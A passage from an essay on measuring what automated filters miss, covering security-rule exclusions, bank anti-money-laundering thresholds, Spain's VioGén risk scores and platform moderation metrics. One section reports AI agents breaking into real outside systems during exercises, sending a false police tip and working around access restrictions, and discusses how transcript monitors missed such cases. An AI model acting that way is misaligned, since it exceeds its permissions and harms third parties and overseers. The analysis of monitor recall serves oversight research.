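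One rule in the collection raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component for managing backup copies. Backup software does this routinely, and ransomware does it just before encrypting files. Maintainers have added 27 exclusions to the rule, kept 24, and replaced the other three with different spellings of the same exclusions. At first each exclusion named a specific program, but in October 2022 a maintainer excluded everything in the standard Program Files folders and left a comment asking users to replace this with the exact applications they run. That exclusion was still unchanged when the study ended three and a half years later, and anyone who installs the rule without editing it gets the broad exclusion.

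Each exclusion can be reasonable on its own. Suppose one removes 20 alerts a day, and one in 50,000 of those alerts is a real attack. It would miss one attack in nearly seven years, which is acceptable in exchange for 20 fewer alerts a day. But an organisation with 500 such exclusions discards 10,000 alerts a day and misses an attack every five days. Nobody decided to accept that rate, because each maintainer considered only one exclusion.

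Removing an exclusion also takes more work than adding one. A maintainer can add one in a single line while the noise is still annoying people. To remove it, someone has to find out why it is there, whether the software that caused the noise is still in use, and whether anything else now depends on it. Of the exclusions that maintainers removed, 76% were removed within a year and almost none after two years. The average rule had fewer than 0.1 exclusions in the collection's early years and about 0.57 by 2026.

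An excluded event never becomes an alert, so a sample of closed alerts can't contain it. But Sigma rules check each log record separately, so an auditor who has the original logs can run a rule without its exclusions and sample the extra matches. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also suggest giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, so that someone has to renew it.

Excluding trusted software from security alerts can seem safe even when that software has been compromised. In March 2023, customers of 3CX, a maker of business phone systems, wrote on the company's forum that the security product SentinelOne was flagging an update to its desktop application. Some thought the warnings were false positives because the update came from a known supplier and had a valid digital signature. About a week after the first posts, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that attackers were using the signed application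 to break into customers' networks. Any customer who had excluded the application after the first alerts would also have silenced the later ones.

### Searching old transcripts for an AI agent's misconduct

AI companies face a similar problem with their own agents. A transcript records an agent's reasoning, its actions and their results, and can cover more than a day of work. The agents produce far more transcripts than staff can read, so automated monitors select which ones a person should see. A miss is a transcript that shows serious misconduct but that no person sees.

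Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Staff found that set in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and it contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

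The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months because its transcript was never on the list to be scanned, so a better monitor would not have helped. The delay also made the incident harder to learn from. Anthropic had not yet studied it as closely as the others, partly because it involved an early version of a model that was by then out of date.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

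Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of the search. Even if they had been independent planted cases, the result would show only that the search's recall for such incidents is at least 47%, with 95% confidence. The four incidents are weaker evidence than planted cases would be, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search, and they all came from exercises built by the same outside partner.

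Random sampling could not settle the question either. The first pass set aside about 472 million transcripts, and showing that they contain fewer than ten such incidents would require checking about 141 million at random and finding none. The best argument for the first pass is instead that a model can hardly break into a system over the internet without leaving some address in the transcript, though this holds only if the transcripts are complete.

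The second pass used Claude to judge other Claude models, so the reviewer may have made some of the same errors. Anthropic later tested several kinds of monitor on the known incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one newer type, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the incident that worried the company most.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further actions, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around access restrictions. Some involved US government sites. Anthropic says the cases identified so far had minimal impact, but there may be others that have not been found. Fortune reported the same month that one of the cases was a false tip about unsolved murders, which a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. The police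 called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Such searches can also turn up less serious problems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, monitors run over recent evaluations found that models had used several errors in the setup of test environments, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. These near misses are more common than serious incidents, so a company can collect enough of them to estimate a monitor's recall, but its recall may be lower for serious incidents.

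### Measuring what a transcript scanner misses

Mohl and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to scan for flaws in agents' tests, and people checked a sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts. Recall varied widely between kinds of flaw and between models.

| Flaw in the test | Confirmed cases | Recall, GPT-5.4 (95% interval) | Recall, Sonnet 4.6 | Recall if either flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
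| Agent could find the answer | 62 | 70% (58–84%) | 42% | 75% |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 25% (13–51%) | 45% | 61% |
| Agent could guess the answer | 19 | 93% (80–100%) | 44% | 93% |
| Broken tools | 10 | 74% (42–100%) | 17% | 78% |

Weighting the sample lowered GPT-5.4's recall in the second row from 70% to 25%. The model had flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed cases, but the researchers had checked a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones. To correct for this, they weighted each case by one over its probability of being sampled.

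Even these estimates may be too high. The reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to overlook the same flaws. They also disagreed about many borderline cases, especially where a judgement depended on what the test's designers had intended. The figures are low partly because the researchers did not try to get the best possible performance from either model.

These flaws were more common than serious misconduct, yet none reached the target of 100 confirmed cases. Anthropic's search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts. At that rate, finding 100 would take about 12 billion transcripts, so any realistic estimate of recall for such incidents has to come from planted cases.

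Planting misconduct in a transcript is harder than planting a suspicious email, because the agent has to misbehave. When Mohl and colleagues gave agents access to the correct solutions, the agents often did the task without using them, even when that meant failing. When the researchers instead told agents to do something blatant, such as announcing that they had the answer, the scanners almost always detected it, but real violations are rarely so obvious.

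Re-creating the conditions of a real incident may work better. Anthropic built simulated exercises modelled on its own incidents, and in one, Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs. At that rate, about 200 runs would produce 59 violations, enough to show a recall of at least 95% if the monitor caught them all. As with any planted cases, the result would apply only to misconduct of that kind.

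Outsiders have to judge a company's monitoring mostly from what the company shows them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed that part of the report in October 2026 and agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

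Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks, and ai.rud.is notes that the company had not noticed it earlier. A monitor that isn't running produces no alerts, just like one that is running and finds nothing. Sending planted cases along the same route as real traffic every week would distinguish the two within days.

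## Bank transactions and police risk scores

US banks must watch their customers' payments for signs of money laundering. At a large bank, a monitoring system checks payments against rules called scenarios, such as one for cash deposits that exceed a certain total within five days. When payments match a scenario, the system raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether the activity is suspicious. If it is, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the monitoring requirements. Payments that raise no alert make up the discarded pile.

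Under the rules described in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), a bank must report transactions of at least $5,000 that it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect involve illegal funds, evade the reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. A miss is therefore a transaction that the bank should have reported, even if no one ever proves a crime. An investigator can often judge this from the bank's records, so the bank can audit the transactions its filter discarded without waiting for a conviction.

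A bank can audit its alert threshold through below-threshold testing. Investigators review a sample of activity that fell just short of raising an alert, as if it had raised one. If they find many transactions that the bank should have reported, the threshold is too high.

The systems in this section are older than today's AI filters. The two banks used rules with fixed thresholds, and Spain's police add up weighted answers to a questionnaire. But the failures came from how the organisations set thresholds, chose what to monitor and responded to tests, and an organisation with a newer filter has to make the same decisions. Rules are easier to audit in one respect, because an auditor can work out what a rule can't catch by reading it, but has to test a trained model to find out.

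### How U.S. Bank capped its alerts

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how, from at least 2009 until July 2014, U.S. Bank set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. The bank ran 22 scenarios and capped the six that generated the most alerts, based on how many alerts its staff could handle. In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators.

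The bank had been running below-threshold tests since 2007. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018), the tests regularly showed that the bank should have reported more than 25% of the sampled transactions, and sometimes as many as 80%. In November 2011, staff put the average for the past year at 50%. Employees asked for lower thresholds and more investigators, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped them because they kept revealing a problem it wasn't fixing.

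The caps were one reason that suspicious activity went unread. Another was that once an account had raised an alert, the system blocked new alerts from the same scenarios for 90 days, however suspicious the later activity was. A 2013 review of three scenarios found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. Another review that year, of wire transfers, found alerts on more than 57,000 customers, of whom the bank had reviewed fewer than 100. Alerts that nobody opens also count as discarded, even if the system records them as raised.

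The bank later reassessed the six months before it began fixing these practices. The review produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports. Most of the reports came from activity that the alert limits had suppressed. Others came from gaps such as cash transfers made at branches by people who weren't customers, which the bank never put through the monitoring system.

### Why the test rate doesn't apply to the whole pile

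About 8.8% of the additional alerts led to a report, far below the 50% average in the tests. Applying the test rate to all 24,179 alerts would have predicted about 12,000 reports, nearly six times the actual number. The comparison is rough because the tests ended before the review period began and the review covered more than the caps. Still, the review's rate should be lower, because the tests sampled only activity just below the limits, where misses are most likely.

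A hypothetical discarded pile of one million transactions shows how misleading the test rate can be.

| Position | Transactions | Share the bank should report | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately below the threshold | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Somewhat lower | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 979,000 | 0.01% | 98 |

A test of the first group finds a miss rate of 50%. Applying that rate to the whole pile gives 500,000 misses, about 300 times the true number. Counting only the misses in the first group would also be wrong, since more than two-thirds are in the other two groups. To estimate the total, the bank would have to sample all three groups and weight each miss it finds according to its probability of being sampled.

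U.S. Bank could tell that its thresholds were too high without knowing how much it had missed in total. If half the activity just below a threshold is reportable, the threshold should come down. The bank could then test the activity just below the new threshold and repeat the process until the reportable share fell to a level it had chosen in advance. It would still need to sample the remaining activity at random to catch schemes that use many small payments.

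### When an organisation stops the test

A below-threshold test creates work when it finds suspicious transactions that the filter missed. A bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it first detects the facts that call for one, and a high miss rate is an argument for hiring more investigators. The people who pay for the test may therefore have a reason to end it. In December 2009, U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that a regulator could easily argue that the tests called for more investigations.

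Prosecutors cited both the test results and the bank's decision to stop testing, and in February 2018 the bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced a further $70 million payment to FinCEN at the same time. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000, saying that subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps. In civil cases under these laws, a "willful" violation includes reckless disregard and willful blindness, so a bank can be liable even if it chose not to look.

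Executives at TD Bank discussed the U.S. Bank case that year. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD admitted in its 2024 guilty plea, quotes one of them telling an oversight committee that TD tested below the threshold of every scenario, whereas U.S. Bank had ignored or discontinued such tests. In fact, TD had effectively stopped this testing by the beginning of 2018, and over the next five years it tested one of its roughly 40 US scenarios. The statement attributes this to competing priorities and limited resources, so an audit can also lapse without an embarrassing result to prompt it.

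An organisation can guard against both by fixing the schedule in advance and sending the results to someone who doesn't control the filter's budget. U.S. Bank lacked that separation even in its routine checks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found in 2010 that the employee who had validated the monitoring software was also one of the people mainly responsible for it.

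### The transactions TD Bank never monitored

Even a complete set of threshold tests would have missed TD Bank's largest gap, because the sampling frame excluded transactions that never reached the bank's monitoring system. Between January 2018 and April 2024, these made up 92% of transactions by number (14.6 billion) and 74% by value (about $18.3 trillion). They included transfers between accounts at the bank, domestic clearing house payments and most cheques.

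The bank's payment records for the period contained nearly 16 billion transactions, but its monitoring system had received fewer than a tenth of them. Comparing the two totals for each type of payment would have exposed the gap without reviewers or any judgement about what is suspicious.

TD Bank's own staff already knew, however. In 2012 the bank raised its risk rating for domestic clearing house payments, largely because it wasn't monitoring them, and an executive rejected a proposal to start monitoring them. Another employee raised the issue in 2019 and 2020, again without success. According to the Department of Justice, the bank expected budgets to stay flat from year to year, and nearly all the changes it made to its scenarios reduced the number of alerts.

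Two smaller gaps would have needed different audits. In 2020 the bank added payments made through Zelle, a mobile payment service, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days, but the bank limited personal Zelle payments to $10,000 in 30 days, so Zelle activity alone could hardly ever raise an alert. Most Zelle payments were much smaller than the threshold, so a sample from just below it would have contained few typical ones, and a random sample of everything in the system would have contained more.

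The other gap was a group of scenarios for flagging large cash transactions by businesses, which the bank switched off in 2011 to recalibrate and didn't restore until late 2022. Two money-laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in cash through the bank without triggering these scenarios. Planting a test record of large cash deposits by a business would have revealed the gap quickly, because the scenarios would have produced no alert.

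A second detector did pick up one of the networks. Throughout 2020, regular reports on cash transactions and official bank cheques identified accounts linked to the network as extreme outliers. The only recipient was an executive who didn't read the reports carefully because she assumed that colleagues were getting them too.

In all, three networks moved about $670 million through TD Bank accounts. The bank and its parent company pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties. These were the largest penalties the Department of Justice had ever imposed under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.

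Similar gaps still occur. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The law firm Troutman reports that the case involved more than 50,000 unmonitored foreign-currency wires worth over $10 billion, and that the company had failed to fix monitoring problems identified in a 2018 settlement.

### What the rules require now

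Federal rules require a bank to have internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, staff training and continuing checks on customers, including monitoring for suspicious transactions. FinCEN's summary of these duties doesn't mention below-threshold testing by name. Banks have a lot of freedom in deciding how to test their programmes.

New York's rule is more specific. *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, usually called Part 504, also requires an annual compliance finding from the board or a senior officer. Recor (2021), in *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations*, lists the rule's requirements for monitoring systems. An institution must document its scenarios, thresholds and assumptions, and test the whole system before and after introducing it. Where relevant, the tests must cover scenario logic, model validity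 and data mapping (how records travel from the bank's other systems into the monitoring system). A proper check of data mapping could find a gap like TD Bank's. The list doesn't include below-threshold testing either, but testing scenario logic and thresholds gives a bank an obvious reason to do it.

Federal guidance on testing models became less strict in April 2026, when the banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) says the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. The bulletin also explains that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that lets a language-model agent close alerts still has to meet the legal duty to monitor, but this guidance doesn't tell it how to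 test the agent.

Enforcement may also narrow. Under a proposal FinCEN (2026) published in April, once a bank has properly established its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. Morrison Foerster still described these changes as proposals in late October. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) notes that FinCEN accepts a programme can be effective without detecting every illicit transaction. That is reasonable, but a bank that doesn't test the transactions its filter discards can't tell whether it is missing a few illicit ones or most of them.

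Regulators still impose large penalties. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America. The OCC had found in 2024 that the bank lacked appropriate thresholds for deciding which alerts to investigate, according to Vixio's *Latest Payments News*. Such thresholds act as a second filter, which discards some of the alerts that the first filter raises.

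### How Spain's police score the risk to women

Police in Spain use a score to help decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. The Interior Ministry introduced the system, VioGén, in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer interviews the woman and marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. VioGén adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Police may guard her around the clock at the extreme level, but at the lower levels she mostly gets follow-up calls.

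VioGén doesn't discard cases completely. Police reassess a woman at low risk within 60 days, and officers can raise her level but not lower it. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. A miss is a case in which VioGén scored a woman who needed protection as negligible or low risk.

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes how the designers set the thresholds for an earlier version. They wanted few false negatives, most of the serious cases to score above medium, and the number of cases at each level to be proportionate to the resources available for protection. U.S. Bank's caps also depended on staffing, but the bank hid them from its regulator, while VioGén's designers published their criteria. Limited resources are a legitimate reason to rank cases, but they don't reduce the danger in cases below the threshold.

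### Fifty-five of 98 killings

A New York Times investigation, reprinted by The Star, examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed by current or former partners after VioGén had scored them. The system had rated 55 of the women (56%) as negligible or low risk.

The score was still somewhat related to the danger. Of 92,000 active cases, 83% were at one of the two lowest levels. If the score had nothing to do with the danger, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have been at those levels, instead of 55. Relative to their numbers, women with higher scores were about four times as likely to be among those killed. This ratio is uncertain because the killings span many years and the share of low scores has changed. In 2015, that share was 94% of active cases, which would raise the ratio to about 13.

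The same check weakens another well-known figure. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a leaked document showing that 14 of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had a low or non-specific risk score. Since 94% of all women were at those levels, we would expect about 14 of the 15 to be there even if the score had no predictive value. But 15 cases are too few to show that the score had no predictive value.

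Protection complicates all these comparisons, because police act on the score before anyone sees the outcome. Suppose that without protection, partners would have killed 100 women with higher scores and 55 with lower ones. The score would then have identified 65% of the women in mortal danger. If police saved 57 of the 100, there would be 43 killings among women with higher scores and 55 among those with lower ones, the same as in the Times investigation, and the score would seem to have identified only 44% of them.

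The Interior Ministry also objects that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner from the one the woman had reported. It says killings are too rare to predict accurately, since about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who reported violence were later killed. The scores of all 247 women killed after an assessment would have allowed a more complete analysis, but the ministry declined to release them.

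The ministry's main evidence that VioGén works is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Police practice, the law and women's willingness to report violence may also have changed, and there is no comparison group. Eticas cites researchers who consider one impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons. Even if VioGén caused the whole reduction, the figure wouldn't show how many women it misclassified. Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence, told the BBC that police protection substantially lowers the chance of further violence. If he is right, a wrongly low score does more harm, because it deprives the woman of effective protection.

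Repeat attacks are more useful than killings for studying misses because they are more common. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk have reported further harm. Across the roughly 76,000 active cases at those levels, that is between 6,000 and 11,000 women, not counting those who never reported a second attack. Not all of these cases were scoring errors, since a low risk isn't zero, but an auditor could learn a lot from a modest sample of them.

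### The Eticas audit and the ministry's reply

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, offered the ministry a free and confidential audit in 2018. The ministry never took up the offer or provided its data. Eticas then audited VioGén from the outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of survivors. They combined public court records of killings with interviews with 31 women whom VioGén had assessed, and questioned seven lawyers.

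Court records show that of 475 killings of women between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén, only 126 followed a report to the police. The other 73% of the women had no score, so a better formula or a lower threshold couldn't have helped them. Like TD Bank's unmonitored payments, they were outside the sampling frame, but the reasons here included fear, shame and dependence on the attacker.

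The interviews suggest that the answers entered into VioGén are often poor. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered while in shock, and others found the questions ambiguous. The women came through a survivors' network rather than a random sample, so the percentage may not hold for everyone. But their accounts suggest that some misses can't be found by checking the arithmetic or rereading the form.

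López-Ossorio dismissed the audit because Eticas hadn't used VioGén's data. In BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025), he asked how anyone could interpret the data without access to it. He also said an external audit could endanger the women on record and compromise VioGén's procedures. The first objection is a fair criticism of the results, but the ministry had created the problem by withholding the data. The second is a reason to control an auditor's access, and Eticas had offered to work confidentially.

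The ministry has revised VioGén several times. In March 2019 it added a separate homicide risk calculation, which can automatically raise a woman's risk level. López-Ossorio told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled after the change. The share of active cases at medium risk or above rose from 10.6% in 2018 to 12.9% in 2021. The BBC reported in 2025 that the ministry would soon abolish the "negligible" level. Removing it would help the women now rated negligible if they got more protection, but it would help them less if police treated them as they now treat women at low risk.

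A second assessment of randomly chosen cases could measure the remaining misses directly. Unlike approving rejected loans, it would only add attention, and no one would have to go without protection. A specialist who didn't know the first score would interview each woman again and, with her consent, speak to other people who might have seen the violence. Luz, a woman in the Times investigation, had withheld information from officers she knew and repeatedly received a low score. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her score rose to extreme and police protected her around the clock.

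If specialists reassessed 400 randomly chosen women with low scores and rated 40 of them at medium risk or higher, the 95% interval for the rate would be about 7% to 13%, or 5,500 to 10,200 among 76,000 women. These ratings would be judgements, not proven forecasts, but police could act on all 40 cases immediately.

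## Content moderation

Anyone can come across a harmful post that a social network's filter missed, whereas outsiders rarely learn which payments a bank's filter discarded. The post stays visible to users, but moderators see only what enters their queue. When a platform automatically removes a legitimate post, the audience never learns that it existed, but the author may notice and appeal.

A platform can also demote a post, showing it to fewer people without taking it down. The author still sees the post in its usual place, and a small audience might just mean that few people were interested. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict content. An author who gets no explanation may never suspect a demotion, and so never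 appeal.

### Why a 97% proactive rate can go with 10% recall

Many platforms publish a proactive rate as evidence that their filters work. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines it as the number of items that Meta found and acted on before any user reported them, divided by all the items it acted on. The rates are usually high. Facebook (2021) put its rate for hate speech above 97%. TikTok's rate for videos was 99.3% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*.

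Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules and a platform removes 100 of them, 97 of which its AI found before any user reported them. The proactive rate is 97 / 100, or 97%, which leaves out the 900 posts the platform didn't remove. The platform's recall is 100 / 1,000, or 10%, and the AI's own recall is 97 / 1,000, or 9.7%.

The proactive rate can rise while moderation gets worse. If the platform makes its report button harder to find, user reports might lead to one removal instead of three. The platform would then remove 98 posts, and its proactive rate would rise to 99% while its recall fell to 9.8%.

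Violations that are easy to detect can also raise the rate. Meta gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If a platform normally removes 10 million posts, 8 million of them proactively, blocking that link would raise its rate from 80% to 90% without improving how it finds anything else. The rate measures how far a platform relies on its users to find the harmful posts it removes. Meta acknowledges that the rate doesn't reflect the violations it failed to detect.

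### Sampling what people saw

Platforms get closer to measuring misses when they sample what users saw. Meta publishes the share of views that went to rule-breaking content and calls it prevalence. YouTube calls its version the violative view rate. Both leave out posts that the platform removes before anyone sees them, so they differ from the prevalence of incoming items in the running example.

Facebook (2019) compares the method to testing air for pollutants. The platform draws a random sample of views, so a post seen by a million people is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post seen by one. People label each sampled post, and the share of sampled views that went to rule-breaking posts is the estimate for all views. If 20 of 10,000 sampled views went to rule-breaking posts, the estimate is 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.12% to 0.31%.

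*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, describes a more elaborate procedure. A classifier gives each video a risk score between 0 and 1. YouTube divides views into four score ranges, plus a fifth group for videos without a score, and samples thousands of views a day across the five groups. Trained reviewers judge the videos, and YouTube weights the results by each group's share of all views. Every day it adjusts the number of views it draws from each group, based on the violation rates of the past 90 days.

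Barnett tested the design on an invented population in which 0.2% of views broke the rules. With 4,000 sampled views a day, the daily estimate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would have needed about 6,800 views to be as precise. Averaging 91 such days gives a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points, which matches what YouTube was publishing at the time. Barnett did not assess the quality of the reviewers' decisions or have access to the underlying data.

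The figures below come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and Google's *Transparency Report*.

| Content | Earlier share of views | Later share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) |
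| All rule-breaking videos except spam, YouTube | 0.63–0.72% (Q4 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (Q4 2024) |

None of these figures measures recall. To calculate recall in views, a platform would need to know how many people would have seen the posts it removed, but it can't observe those views because the removals prevented them. The rate also depends on what people post. If users upload twice as many violent videos during a war and the filter still removes 90% of them, the rate roughly doubles while recall stays the same. Meta attributes the 2026 rise in violent content to real-world events, which may be right, but the rate alone can't confirm it.

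The rate also changes when the rules change. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised YouTube's rate in early 2025. Videos that had been acceptable became violations, so the rise didn't mean the filter had got worse.

### Harms that barely change the rate

A sample of views can measure common violations well but is likely to miss rare ones. At 4,000 views a day, a quarter's sample contains about 364,000 views. If one view in ten million shows something extremely harmful, the sample would include such a view about once every seven years. On a platform with a trillion views a quarter, people would see that kind of content 100,000 times every quarter. The estimate also counts every violating view equally, whether it shows a nude photograph or a credible threat that only the victim saw.

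Problems in a small language may barely change the overall violation rate. Suppose a language accounts for 0.1% of views, and 2% of those views break the rules, compared with 0.2% elsewhere. The overall rate would be 0.2018%, too close to 0.2% for anyone to notice. An evenly drawn quarterly sample would include about 364 views in that language, about seven of them violations, so the platform could detect the problem if it calculated a separate rate for the language. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) includes a suggestion from outside experts to publish prevalence by region.

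Platforms publish no prevalence estimates for some content. Maynard's dataset of Meta's reports covers about 16 policy areas, but Meta publishes prevalence for only five. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it couldn't provide prevalence figures for misinformation in the same way as for bullying. Platforms also can't label messages that end-to-end encryption prevents them from reading, and outsiders can't check platforms' labels for posts in closed groups.

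Labelling errors matter too, especially when violations are rare. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work. If that is correct, users may have seen no more nudity than before, and the earlier figures were probably too low.

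### Who appeals and who reports

Appeals are a poor basis for estimating how often a platform wrongly removes posts, because authors decide for themselves whether to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wronged authors appeal and 2% of the others do, there are 28,000 appeals. If the platform judges them all correctly, it reverses 10,000 removals, or 36% of those appealed. If a confusing form cut the appeal rate among wronged authors to 3%, the platform would reverse 3,000 of 21,000, or 14%, even though 10% of all removals would still be wrong.

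The EU figures need the same caution. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026) reports that platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of 165 million internal appeals over two years. That is the reversal rate for appealed decisions, not the error rate for all decisions. The total of almost 50 million reversals, also reported in the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), is more informative because it shows that errors are numerous, but it is only a rough lower bound on their number.

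Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People who appeal to them probably have unusually strong cases, and the bodies may not get the evidence they need. SpaceDaily reports that one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received no content from YouTube and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes involving the platform. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*.

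A random sample of removed posts avoids this bias. Meta checks a sample of the content it acted on to estimate what share broke the rules, which it calls enforcement precision. In mid-2026 the figure was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The other 8–9% are wrongful removals, whether or not anyone appealed. The estimate still relies on Meta's reviewers to apply its rules correctly.

User reports are biased evidence of harmful posts that the filter missed. A post gets reported only if someone sees it, objects to it and thinks reporting it is worthwhile. A platform that receives fewer reports may therefore have less harmful content, or its users may have given up on reporting it. A controversial but legitimate post may also attract thousands of reports.

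### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common reporting template that includes accuracy, precision and recall. The largest platforms first had to use it for the second half of 2025, with reports due by the end of February 2026.

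Outside experts asked Facebook in 2019 to publish recall and precision, according to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Under the DSA transparency template, platforms have to report recall "for automatically removed content", but there is no set method for finding the violations they missed. If an AI flags a post and a moderator removes it, a platform could reasonably count the post as one that automation missed. Low recall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that harmful posts stayed up.

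Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The three measures together reveal what share of the tested items broke the rules, provided the platform calculated all three on the same items:

share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision).

For the running example, the formula gives 0.5%, which is the correct prevalence. The last column of the table applies it to the platforms.

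| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Calculated share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
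| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

TikTok and Facebook can't have measured the same thing when they reported recall of 93.8% and 52%. About 96% of the items behind TikTok's figures broke the rules, although TikTok removes only about 0.7% of uploaded videos. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, the same figure as its reported recall. TikTok probably counted only the violations it had found and calculated the share that automation had handled. If so, its recall, like the proactive rate, leaves out harmful posts that nobody found.

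The items behind Facebook's figures seem much more like ordinary posts, so its reported recall may be a real estimate. If so, Facebook's automated systems failed to remove 48% of violating content, though moderators may have removed some of it. Facebook could also report 100% accuracy, presumably rounded, because violations are so rare that missing half of them hardly affects accuracy.

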